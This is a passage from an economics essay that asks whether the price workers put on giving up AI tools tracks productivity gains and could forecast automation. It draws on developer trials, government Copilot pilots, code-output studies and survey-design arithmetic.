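The last column gives a rough test of whether developers refused because of price. A developer who thinks AI makes him 1.25 times faster would need to value his time at $450 an hour for refusing to make sense. Few do, so he should usually have joined. One who thinks AI makes him three times faster could sensibly decline if he values his time at a little over $100 an hour, which is believable for a skilled programmer. METR's survey respondents reported a median speed gain of three times a few months later. Price could therefore explain the refusals if the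 developers believed AI made them much faster, whether or not they were right.

One developer in the second trial said he avoided entering jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 by hand. On average, entering such a job would have earned him $550 for nine extra hours of work, or $61 an hour, so he might withhold it even if he didn't value his time especially highly.

By the same arithmetic, one refusal from the first trial looks odd. A developer said afterwards that he was unlikely to join a future round because he didn't want to do half his work without AI. If he shared the general belief that AI had cut his time by 20 percent, turning down $150 an hour would imply that his time was worth $1,350 an hour. He may have thought that AI saved him far more than 20 percent, or he may have hated working without it. He was also talking about a study that did not yet exist, so he gave up no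 money by saying this.

The pay cut makes the refusals harder to interpret. At $150 an hour, a developer whose time is worth $100 an hour gains by entering every task, however much AI would speed it up. At $50 an hour, the same developer would do better to withhold any task that AI does more than three times as fast. The pay cut could therefore have caused many of the refusals even if AI had not improved. From its interviews and surveys, METR concluded that the main cause was developers' rising expectations of AI, and that lower pay probably contributed.

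People also decline studies for reasons unrelated to AI. They may dislike listing their tasks in advance and recording their hours. If avoiding this is worth $20 per paid hour, the $50 is effectively $30, and the developer who thinks AI makes him three times faster might decline even if his time is worth only a little over $60. Someone who would have to turn down $80-an-hour freelance work to take part has reason to decline whatever he thinks of AI.

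METR could separate these reasons by randomly offering developers different rates and inviting some of them to an otherwise identical study that allows AI on every task. The difference between the two studies' refusal rates at each level of pay would show what share of developers declined because of the limits on AI. The pay needed to recruit those developers would put a price on giving up AI, based on real decisions.

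### Which uplift a price should track

Even if nobody refused, a trial's result and an honest price might differ because they measure different things. METR distinguishes three kinds of uplift. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work a person did before she had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster it makes the work she chooses to do with it. Uplift in value is how much more her output is worth once she has adjusted what she works on.

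METR's example is an engineer with an eight-hour day. Before AI, she writes four documents and four pull requests (proposed code changes), each taking an hour. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. She still spends four hours on each kind of work, so she now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, her old tasks would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33 percent. Her new tasks take eight hours with AI and would have taken twelve by hand, an uplift of 50 percent. The uplift in value is between these two, depending on how well extra pull requests substitute for documents. If value is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, as METR supposes for illustration, it rises from 4 to 5.66, or 41 percent.

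| Kind of uplift | If AI makes pull requests twice as fast | If they take five hours by hand and one with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | 33% | 67% |
| Value | 41% | 124% |
| New tasks | 50% | 200% |

Economists face the same problem when they measure the cost of living. When beef gets cheaper, the saving on last year's shopping understates the benefit, because people can now switch to beef. The saving on this year's shopping overstates it, because they would have bought less beef at the old price. Similarly, uplift on the tasks the engineer did before AI understates the benefit, and uplift on the tasks she does with AI overstates it, as long as she divides her time sensibly and knows how much AI helps. The first trial gives us some reason to doubt that engineers know this.

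The price of giving up AI should track the uplift in value. An engineer who loses AI for a month can go back to writing four pull requests a day instead of writing eight by hand. In the first example, her output would fall from 5.66 to 4, a loss of 29 percent, but she would imagine losing a third if she thought about how long her present work would take by hand. In the second example, she would lose 55 percent but imagine losing two-thirds.

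A month may be too short for her to change her plans, though. If she has already promised the eight pull requests, she will have to write them by hand or disappoint people, so her price should be closer to the new-tasks figure. Over a year, she could promise fewer pull requests.

METR's trials probably measure a gain between the old-tasks and new-tasks figures, because the developers chose their tasks knowing they might not have AI. Once developers withhold the tasks that AI does best, the result moves towards the old-tasks figure. Surveys about speed tend to get the new-tasks figure, because people think about what they did last week. So a trial can easily show a smaller gain than the price workers would honestly give implies, and a speed survey can easily show a larger one.

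Someone may use AI to build a small website thirty times as fast as she could by hand, when she would not have built it without AI. METR calls this a "Cadillac task". If she would not have spent even an hour building the site by hand, losing it should add less than an hour's pay to the amount she would want for giving up AI.

### Code written and code shipped

A developer can also become much faster at their own part of the work while their company gains little. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 and recorded when each began using three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. It matched each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI.

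Developers who used all three kinds wrote about seventeen times as many lines of code and made 180 percent more commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. But they worked on only 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a "weak link". AI writes the code, but people still have to review and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a very poor replacement for the other. In a simplified version with one stage of each, weighted equally, the formula is:

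*Output = (½ × code^−3 + ½ × review^−3)^(−1/3)*

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. Both inputs start at 1. If the amount of review stays the same, doubling the amount of code raises output by 21 percent, and increasing it tenfold raises output by 26 percent. Further increases would add almost nothing.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar bottleneck in records from 718 companies. After companies adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Software output and employment did not increase as much as coding did.

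Neither study randomly assigned the tools. Developers may adopt a tool just as they start a big project, which would make it look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out, for example by checking that tools without AI produced no similar jump. But they estimated that autocomplete increased commits by about 40 percent, while three randomized trials covering nearly 5,000 developers found an increase of about 14 percent, according to Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* The trials covered different developers, so error doesn't explain the whole gap, but the figures for newer tools may also be somewhat high.

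Because commits rose much more than releases, the worker's price could be higher than the employer's. A developer who makes nearly three times as many commits with AI could want a great deal of money to go back to writing them by hand. The employer sells the releases, so it should base its price on the 30 percent increase in releases. Even that price could be too high, because Demirer and colleagues found that developers published more new apps but people did not use new apps more in total.

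Anthropic has reported that its staff merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. Kwa, writing in METR's research notes, infers from this that coding agents plausibly more than double what an individual researcher at Anthropic gets done. That would be a very large gain, but much smaller than the eightfold rise in merged code.

### Civil servants who would not go back

Office workers have taken part in much larger but weaker trials. From September to December 2024, 20,000 British government employees used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook (Government Digital Service, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment*, 2025). They saved an average of 26 minutes a day, according to IDM's *UK Government Trial finds Copilot is a timesaver*. The Government Digital Service found that 82 percent would not want to go back to working without it.

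That last figure is like the answer to a WTA question with an offer of zero. It shows that 82 percent wanted something to give up Copilot, but not whether they wanted £1 or £500. In the Stanford survey of March 2026, about 73 percent of users would have refused $1 to give up all their AI tools for a month, and half would have accepted about $11. So most of the 82 percent who refused to give up Copilot for nothing may have valued it very little.

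An Australian government trial had a similar result. The Decoder reported that more than 80 percent of the 827 people who answered the question wanted to keep Copilot, but only a third of users had opened it daily.

The British Department for Business and Trade evaluated its pilot of 1,000 Copilot licences. About 70 percent of the users were volunteers, who probably liked AI more than their colleagues did, and the department chose the rest at random. Copilot saved time on written work but made some other tasks slower, and the evaluators found no evidence that it had raised productivity, according to Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025). They had no proper comparison of output with and without the tool, so they could have missed a gain.

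The Department for Business and Trade asked staff without Copilot whether colleagues who had it were getting more done, and they had not noticed any improvement. It also found that users spent some of the extra time on tasks they took on only because they had Copilot, which sound a lot like METR's Cadillac tasks.

A bigger pilot at the Department for Work and Pensions was more positive. *Copilot trial* (Markson, 2026) reports that 3,549 staff saved an average of 19 minutes a day, that 73 percent thought their work was better and that 65 percent felt more fulfilled. If Copilot made the working day more pleasant, the payment staff would want for giving it up would include that benefit, which a count of letters written or cases closed would leave out.

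### Trials that nobody has reason to refuse

Researchers can avoid most refusals by giving everyone the same short task, because the people who rely on AI most have less reason to stay away if they lose it only for an afternoon. Imas reports that in a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot, an early autocomplete tool, programmers wrote a simple web server 55.8 percent faster with AI. But few programmers spend most of their time writing simple web servers. If AI halves the time for a task that takes up a tenth of a worker's week, it saves 5 percent of the week, and the worker's price for giving up AI should reflect that 5 percent.

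Short tasks also need a simple test of whether the work is good enough, and an automatic test can be too lenient. A March 2026 study in METR's research notes found that software project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard set of tests.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that keeps the fixed task but lets everybody use AI. Participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Some used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others its newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

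The pilot covers only one task and doesn't compare either model with working by hand. But it suggests that it would be useful to ask people how much they would need to be paid to go back to last year's model for a month. They could answer from recent memory, without imagining working with no AI at all.

If researchers asked workers what they would need to be paid to go back to the previous model each time a new one came out, they could add up the answers. Someone who wants $200 to go from the new model to the old one, and another $300 to go from the old one to nothing, should want $500 to give up AI. (Uplifts multiply, so if the old model made her 1.5 times as fast as working without AI, and the new one makes her 1.8 times as fast as the old one on the same task, the new one makes her 2.7 times as fast as working without AI.) Errors in the answers would add up too, and after several years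 the total might be of little use.

METR (2026) estimated the speedup from AI without asking volunteers to work without it. A language model read transcripts of staff using Claude Code and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have taken by hand. This method almost certainly overstates the speedup, because the transcripts leave out work done without AI and because staff are usually quicker than a typical engineer at the tasks they specialize in. The transcripts came from seven people in one month, and METR checked the model's time estimates against only 34 known cases.

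### When the price and the trial disagree

Each method has blind spots, and the price covers some things that the others leave out.

| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Real tasks, AI allowed at random | Time spent on real work | People and tasks that stay away, effort, some differences in quality |
| One fixed task for everyone | Speed or quality on identical work | Whether the task matters, the freedom to change tasks |
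| Records of work done | Large numbers of people, finished output | Why people took up the tool, effort, most of quality |
| Asking people how much AI helps | All kinds of work, including new tasks | People's mistakes about themselves |
| Price of giving up AI | Effort, enjoyment, new tasks, private use | Most of the employer's gain, people's mistakes about themselves |

METR's first trial covered 16 people and cost about $74,000 in pay, at two hours a task and $150 an hour. Its survey covered 349 people and cost about $49,000. METR expects trials to become more expensive, and the increase could be steep. If half the tasks are done with AI and half by hand, a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 by hand would average $1,650 in pay at the original rate.

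When a trial finds no gain in speed but workers still want a lot of money to give up the tool, as might have happened with Cursor in 2025, the trial is a better guide to output than the price. But the tool may still be worth that much to the workers if it makes their work easier. Researchers could check by showing developers their own timings and asking for their prices again. If the prices fell sharply, they had been based mostly on a mistake about speed.

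The price deserves more weight when many people refuse to join the trial. If the heaviest users refuse, the trial probably gives a lower bound on AI's effect, and a rising price is better evidence that the gains are growing than a trial that keeps finding small gains. But the price is a poor guide to how large the gains are, because it also rises if people simply become more confident in AI.

A low price and a large gain in output can both be right, since most of the gain may go to the employer.

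Some disagreements come from comparing different years. METR notes that surveys generally find larger gains than field experiments, but most of those experiments used tools from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys came later. Comparing results for the same period is more informative. METR's survey asked people in early 2026 to look back at March 2025, and the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3 times. The first trial, which covered the same period, found that developers worked more slowly with AI.

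The survey and the trials agree more closely on the trend in AI's effect on productivity than on its level. The median respondent put the gain at 2 times by March 2026, up about 54 percent from 1.3. The ten developers who joined both trials took 18 percent less time with AI in the second, while the full group of 16 had taken 19 percent more in the first. Measured as speed, that is a rise from 0.84 to 1.22 times, or 45 percent. The match could easily be luck, because the second trial's figure comes from only ten developers and the survey relies on people's memories.

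## Testing whether the price foretells automation

If surveys and trials kept agreeing that AI helps developers more each year, the price workers put on giving up AI would be a fair gauge of how useful the tools are. To find out whether the price also predicts automation, a forecaster would have to record translators' prices this year and check three years later whether those with the highest prices were the ones who lost work.

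### What a forecaster needs from the price

Economists watch for recessions using the yield curve, which compares interest rates on long-term and short-term government bonds. Long-term rates are normally higher, but in the United States they have fallen below short-term rates before most recent recessions, usually six months to two years ahead. To serve as an early sign of automation, the price of giving up AI would need a similar record of predicting it.

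For the price to be a useful early sign of automation, a rise would always have to mean a higher risk of automation. The lead time would also have to be known, because a warning that could come true anywhere from one to thirty years later is of little help to someone choosing a training course.

The price would have to avoid false alarms, which is hard when few occupations are in danger. Suppose machines will take a tenth of the jobs in each of 30 occupations out of 300. A price alarm goes off for 24 of those 30 and for one in five of the other 270, which is 54. Fewer than a third of the 78 alarms are then right. The yield curve can also give false alarms. Long-term interest rates fell below short-term ones in 2022, and the recession that many economists expected did not arrive in the next two years.

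Finally, the rule would have to work on data that nobody used to devise it. With hundreds of occupations and a dozen survey questions, the answers to at least one question will correlate with past job losses by chance.

The Stanford series can't pass any of these tests yet. Its four waves between December 2024 and July 2026 give only three changes, none broken down by occupation, and the last was a slight fall. A forecaster who took the earlier rise as a warning would now have no basis for deciding whether the fall means the danger has passed.

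### A price that changes direction

More survey waves won't help if the price can move either way as automation approaches. Suppose a kitchen equipment company pays a translator $5,000 a month to translate its manuals, and its AI tools cost $200 a month. At first the AI produces rough drafts that she has to rewrite. Later it can handle the simple manuals alone, and eventually it translates nearly everything as well as she does.

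| One month | AI drafts, she rewrites | AI handles simple manuals | AI handles nearly everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of her work alone | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Value of the AI's work alone | $0 | $6,000 | $8,000 |
| Value of both together | $10,000 | $11,500 | $11,500 |
| Her price for giving up AI | $600 | $1,500 | nobody asks her |
| The company's price for giving up AI | $1,800 | $3,300 | $4,800 |

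While she works there, the company's price is the value of both together, minus the value of her work alone, minus the tool costs it would save. Once the AI can handle nearly everything, she adds only $3,500 to what it produces alone, so the company lets her go. To replace the AI, it would then have to hire a translator again and pay $5,000 instead of $200. Its price is therefore $4,800, almost her whole salary. (If it couldn't find anyone within the month, it would lose $7,800.)

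The price a translator would accept to give up AI tools rises until she leaves the company and then disappears, because she has nothing left to give up. If the translators who depend most on the tools leave first, the median price among those who remain may fall. A survey would then show a rise followed by a fall, which could equally mean that translators had tried the tools and lost interest.

The employer's price keeps rising here, but it would also rise if the AI only became better at helping her. Suppose the AI's drafts made her twice as fast but were worthless without her. The company might then want $7,000 a month to give up the AI, which is more than her salary, even though her job would be safe.

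A better question is whether the employer would sooner lose the AI or the employee. If it loses the AI, it keeps the value of her work alone and pays her salary. If it loses her, it keeps the value of the AI's work alone and pays for the tools. It would therefore sooner lose her when:

*value of the AI's work alone − tool costs > value of her work alone − her salary*

| What the company has left | AI drafts, she rewrites | AI handles simple manuals | AI handles nearly everything |
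|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps only the translator | $3,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Keeps only the AI | −$200 | $5,800 | $7,800 |
| Keeps both | $4,800 | $6,300 | $6,300 |

The combined value of the worker and the AI cancels out of the comparison, so it doesn't matter how much the AI helps her. Once the AI can handle the simple manuals, the company would rather lose her than the AI, but it still makes the most money by keeping both. A yearly survey could catch this change in preference before she loses her job.

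The question has to cover the whole occupation. A hotel would rather lose any one receptionist than its booking software, and that has probably been true for decades without being much of a sign of automation. Asking the hotel to choose between the software and all its receptionists would be more informative, because the software can't do all of their work, such as showing a guest to a room.

False alarms would still happen. If the AI never got beyond simple manuals, the company might give the same worrying answer for twenty years and still employ the translator. Managers also may not answer truthfully. Few would want to put in writing that they would rather lose their translators than the AI, since the translators might read it. Researchers could instead ask whether the manager would fill a new post or buy the AI.

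### The jobs that ran on email and search

Email and search engines offer a rough check on whether a high price foretells automation. In 2017, the median price people put on giving up email for a year was $8,414, and for search engines it was $17,530. Lawyers, accountants, software developers and market researchers all used both tools heavily, and all four occupations grew in the United States in the 2010s. Reading those prices as a warning would have wrongly suggested that these jobs, and most other office jobs, were about to disappear.

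Some heavy users did badly. Travel agents lost a large part of their jobs after 2000, but mainly because travellers began finding and booking flights themselves. Secretaries lost work partly because managers started writing their own messages. Newspaper reporters lost jobs as advertising moved to search engines and other websites, although search engines could not do their reporting. In each case, much of the damage came from other people's use of the technology. A survey of what travel agents would need to be paid to give up search would therefore have missed the main cause of their job losses.

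This check is only partial because the prices date from 2016 and 2017, when much of the change had already happened, and nobody recorded them by occupation. It can't show whether travel agents' prices rose before their jobs disappeared. It does suggest that relying on a high price alone would have produced many false alarms, and that it may be worth asking an occupation's customers as well as its members.

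The employer's question would have given a more accurate forecast. A company forced to choose between email and all its accountants would have given up email, because email doesn't do accounting.

### What there is to predict so far

A test also needs outcomes that vary, and employment has hardly varied so far. Torsten Slok and Sania Edlich of the investment firm Apollo compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, measuring each one's exposure to AI from records of what people do with Claude. After 2023, real wages in highly exposed occupations grew 6.7 percentage points less than in the others, but employment showed no statistically significant difference (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company’s AI*).

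If researchers had collected prices by occupation in 2023 and used headcount as their outcome, they would have had almost nothing to predict, so they should track pay too. The Apollo paper found the largest pay loss, 10.7 percent relative to less exposed jobs, in the lowest-paid quarter of occupations, and no significant effect in the best-paid quarter. But pay growth can slow for reasons other than automation, and the exposure measure reflects only one AI company's customers.

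The exposed occupations employ about 5.8 million people, or 3.7 percent of American workers. At that proportion, the Stanford sample of 1,908 users would include about 70 of these workers, so a national survey could easily miss what was happening to them.

Companies that build AI publish a more direct measure of automation, the share of work that machines do without a person steering. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found in October that AI was taking over some parts of AI research, but that people remained involved and research overall had not sped up significantly. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. If Google repeated the measurement every year, growth in the remaining 12 percent could be compared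 with what staff say today they would need to be paid to give up AI tools.

A company's public remarks are a poor substitute. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports that at the end of November Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement (AI helping to build its successors) a major factor in the lab's recent progress. His remark doesn't quite contradict the October report, since AI could help a good deal while people still steered most of the changes. But someone choosing an outcome after the fact could use either statement as evidence that the price had been right.

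Automation is also uneven within a single job, which averages hide. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeed at 79 percent of checks on training runs but fail three-quarters of complex coding tasks for running finished models (inference). A researcher who mostly watches training runs therefore has a very different future from one who mostly writes inference code. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results.

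Outside the AI companies, how much AI use looks like automation depends on whose use one counts. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Finds Businesses Are Mainly Using AI to Automate Work* (2025) reported that 77 percent of companies' use of Claude through its programming interface followed automation patterns. LeadDev describes a Google study of 15 million AI interactions that found use to be "overwhelmingly collaborative", with little automation of whole tasks. The Google study included people chatting with an app, while the programming interface is mostly for software that calls the model automatically. A test should use the same source throughout.

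### A test that could start now

Researchers could run the test like this:

1. They publish a list of occupations, the offers they will make and the prediction, before collecting any answers.
2. They offer AI users in each occupation a fixed share of a month's pay to go a month without AI, and record who refuses. They ask managers in the same occupations whether they would sooner go a year without AI or without those workers.
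3. A year later, they look up hours, headcount and pay in government statistics, and measure the share of tasks that AI did without human steering. They look again after two and three years.
4. They check whether the prices improve on a forecast that uses only each occupation's past growth and how much it uses AI.
5. They repeat the whole thing with new data and the same rules.

Without the comparison in the fourth step, the price could seem to be a good predictor even if it predicted no better than past trends. If employment among typists has been falling for thirty years, that trend is enough to predict that it will fall next year.

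Some data for the third step may already exist. Anthropic (2026) has begun to measure how much autonomy users give Claude, and since April it has run a user survey alongside its monthly usage data. Adding a question about price to that survey would be cheap, but the answers would come only from people who use Claude.

The number of occupations a study needs depends on how well the price predicts automation. Suppose the correlation between an occupation's price and its later loss of hours is 0.3, so that price accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in lost hours between occupations. If researchers knew every occupation's median price exactly, they would need about 85 occupations for an 80 percent chance of detecting the correlation. But they have to estimate each median from yes-or-no answers, and the error in those estimates weakens the measured correlation, so they would need more.

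The table assumes that answers within an occupation vary as much as they do in the Stanford survey, and that a typical occupation's median is about twice or half the average.

| AI users surveyed per occupation | Occupations needed | AI users in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 220 | 11,000 |
| 100 | 150 | 15,000 |
| 200 | 120 | 24,000 |
| 400 | 100 | 40,000 |

Surveying a few people in many occupations is cheaper than surveying many people in a few. At $3 a person, surveying about 100 people in each of 150 occupations would cost about $45,000, a little less than METR spent on its survey. Enforcing some of the offers would add to the cost.

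This design tests whether occupations with high prices go on to lose work. Many people would rather know whether occupations with *rising* prices do. That is much harder to test, because it takes two surveys and the errors in both add up. Suppose prices in a typical occupation grow about 20 percent faster or slower than average. With 200 users per occupation in each survey, researchers would need about 900 occupations, and American statistics list only about 800. With 5,000 users per occupation, 120 occupations would be enough, but each survey would need 600,000 people.

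Interviewing the same people each time would bring these numbers down a lot. So would a price list in place of the single offer.

### Token bills, time saved and the wish to delegate

Even if the price passed, it might not be worth collecting if something cheaper forecast just as well.

Companies already know what they spend on tokens. Unlike the worker's price, this spending can still be measured after the worker has gone, because an agent that runs all night unsupervised still uses tokens. But the bill doesn't show whether anyone supervised the agent or whether its work was any good.

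Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, compared the token use of 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, with the number of their commits over five weeks. In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10 percent more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times token use at the 10th percentile.

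Differences between engineers accounted for 79 percent of the variation, and the same people tended to be the heavy users throughout. Some of their tokens may have gone to useful work that never became a commit, since most engineers said they also used the agents for things like research and planning. Agarwal and colleagues couldn't distinguish this work from waste.

The bill also changes for reasons unrelated to automation. When a new model came out in the middle of the study, workers used about 45 percent more tokens for the same number of commits in the weeks they used it. A forecaster watching only the bill would have mistaken this increase for a jump in AI's role.

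Employees can easily inflate their token use by giving an agent pointless tasks. At Meta, one employee built a dashboard where colleagues competed to be the company's biggest token user. Amazon shut down its own leaderboard and called token use a "deeply flawed" measure. Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets, and other companies cap what their staff may spend. Under either kind of rule, the amount spent depends more on the rule than on the work.

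Workers who spend heavily on AI can even be hard to replace. Udinmwen reports that some top researchers' agents run up bills of $23,000 a day. A company would be unlikely to allow that if it thought the researcher's judgment added nothing.

Time saved seems more relevant to automation, since an automated job takes no human time. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated it by asking three AI models how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to write each public code change to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent. In the second quarter of 2026, 41 core contributors produced more than 24 hours' worth of changes, by this estimate, on 8.2 percent of their working days, up from 2 percent a year earlier.

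The year-earlier figure is shaky because it comes from 101 days, about two of which passed the mark. In the next quarter, with 422 days, the share was 0.7 percent, and it has risen every quarter since. Epoch AI treats its estimates as an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something else. For a typical change, the highest of the three models' estimates was 2.5 times the lowest.

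An engineer who knew her days were being scored could write longer code than the job needed, or let an agent add features nobody had asked for. Workers asked directly may instead hide how much time they save. In an anonymous survey at JetBrains, the median coding-agent user in a technical role reported saving 10 hours a week. In most offices, someone who saved that much would have reason not to tell her manager, who might give her 10 more hours of work. Trials would settle the matter, but METR considers its latest one unreliable, mainly because some developers refused to join.

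Preferences about delegation are the easiest evidence to collect. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, 289 American adults each rated nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, by how much of the task they would want an AI to do if it could do everything. On a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task), work averaged 1.96, below travel at 2.40 and communication at 2.37. For work tasks, 11.1 percent of the answers were "the entire amount", compared with 21.1 percent for travel.

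The best predictor of wanting automation was trust in the AI. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with wanting almost half a point more automation. People who had already used AI for a task also wanted more of it automated. Trust and experience grow as tools improve, so the desire for automation that people report might well rise before employers act on it. But advertising might also raise it.

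But workers rarely decide whether their own jobs are automated. A bookkeeper may lose work she wants to keep, while another who would happily hand over the invoices may keep her job because someone must talk to the auditors. Preferences may be a better guide when the people surveyed are customers, who can stop paying for a human. The high scores for travel fit the decline in travel agent jobs.

People who fear losing their jobs because of their answers can tick "none", which is easier than faking a token bill, and nobody can prove they were lying. The Swiss question about safer careers would let researchers see how strong the fear is, which the price of a month without AI doesn't measure.

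### Workers with a reason to hide the truth

Some workers already mislead their employers about AI. Lichtenberg reports that 29 percent of employees admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy in an April 2026 survey of 2,400 knowledge workers and executives by Workplace Intelligence and Writer, which sells AI software. Some entered company secrets into unapproved tools, and others did poor work on purpose to make the AI look bad. Thirty percent of those who admitted to sabotage gave fear for their jobs as the main reason. In another vendor's survey of 1,005 American workers, 13 percent said they had pretended to use AI while doing the task by hand. Vendors have reasons to publish alarming numbers, but even half these rates would distort any indicator based on what workers do or say.

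Gans and Landry (2026) explain in *Training Your Replacement* why this resistance is rational. Their example is Meta, which in April 2026 began recording employees' mouse movements, keystrokes and screens to train its AI systems, while cutting about a tenth of its workforce. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the recording, and by June the company had scaled the programme back.

In the paper's model, a worker can slack off, work in a way that teaches the AI her job, or do her job well while keeping the AI from learning, for example by dealing with customers on unrecorded channels. In a survey the paper cites, 91 percent of full-time American workers named at least one way they could limit the data their employer records about their work.

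The model's surprising result is that a worker who is training her replacement is better off with the AI than without it. Employers keep people working by making the job worth more to them than being out of it, so that dismissal hurts. If the AI will end the job anyway once she has taught it, the threat of dismissal loses force, and the employer has to make the job more attractive. Working from the model's assumptions, the job must be worth at least this much to her:

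*Without AI: cost of effort ÷ chance of being caught slacking*

*With AI: cost of effort ÷ (chance of being caught slacking − chance that the AI finishes learning)*

Suppose doing the work costs her $2,000 a month in effort, and she has about a 50 percent chance each month of being caught if she slacks. Without AI, keeping the job must be worth $4,000 more to her than losing it for her not to slack. If there is also a 25 percent chance each month that the AI finishes learning her job, keeping it must be worth $8,000 more. If asked how much she would need to be paid to have the system withdrawn, she could honestly say $4,000.

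So far this supports using the price as a warning. But Gans and Landry also consider a company that promises her a bonus when the AI has finished learning. If the bonus is as large as the $4,000 her job was worth without AI, she no longer gains from the system, and the company trains it as fast as it can. The price she would truthfully give falls to zero as automation speeds up. A forecaster who ranked the two companies by their workers' prices would wrongly expect the other company to automate first.

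Such bonuses may be rare, since a company can always deny that a particular worker's help finished the job. Nobody has tested the model on real workplaces, and it concerns AI that learns from the worker herself, which describes Meta's plan better than it describes a chatbot she pays for at home.

Dishonest answers could do more damage than honest ones, because the reason to lie may change as automation approaches. Staff who overstate their price to protect their AI budgets have reason to understate it once there is talk of layoffs. A translator who says she would want $3,000 to go without AI is telling her manager that it does a good part of her job, so an answer of $200 would be safer.

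Suppose the true median in her department rises from $1,000 to $1,500 over a year. If staff overstate their price by 20 percent at the start and understate it by 40 percent at the end, the median in the survey falls from $1,200 to $900. The survey then shows a 25 percent drop even though the true price rose by 50 percent.

The outcomes can mislead in the same way. If a worker's colleagues keep the AI from learning, the share of work done without a person stays low, and researchers may record a false alarm even though the price accurately reflected what the AI could do.

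Researchers can measure part of the problem by running the survey through a university instead of the employer and truthfully telling a random half of respondents that managers will see their department's average answer. If that half asked for less than the others, fear was probably lowering their answers, and the difference would be a rough estimate of the effect. Researchers would need to repeat this in every wave, because the fear may change from year to year.
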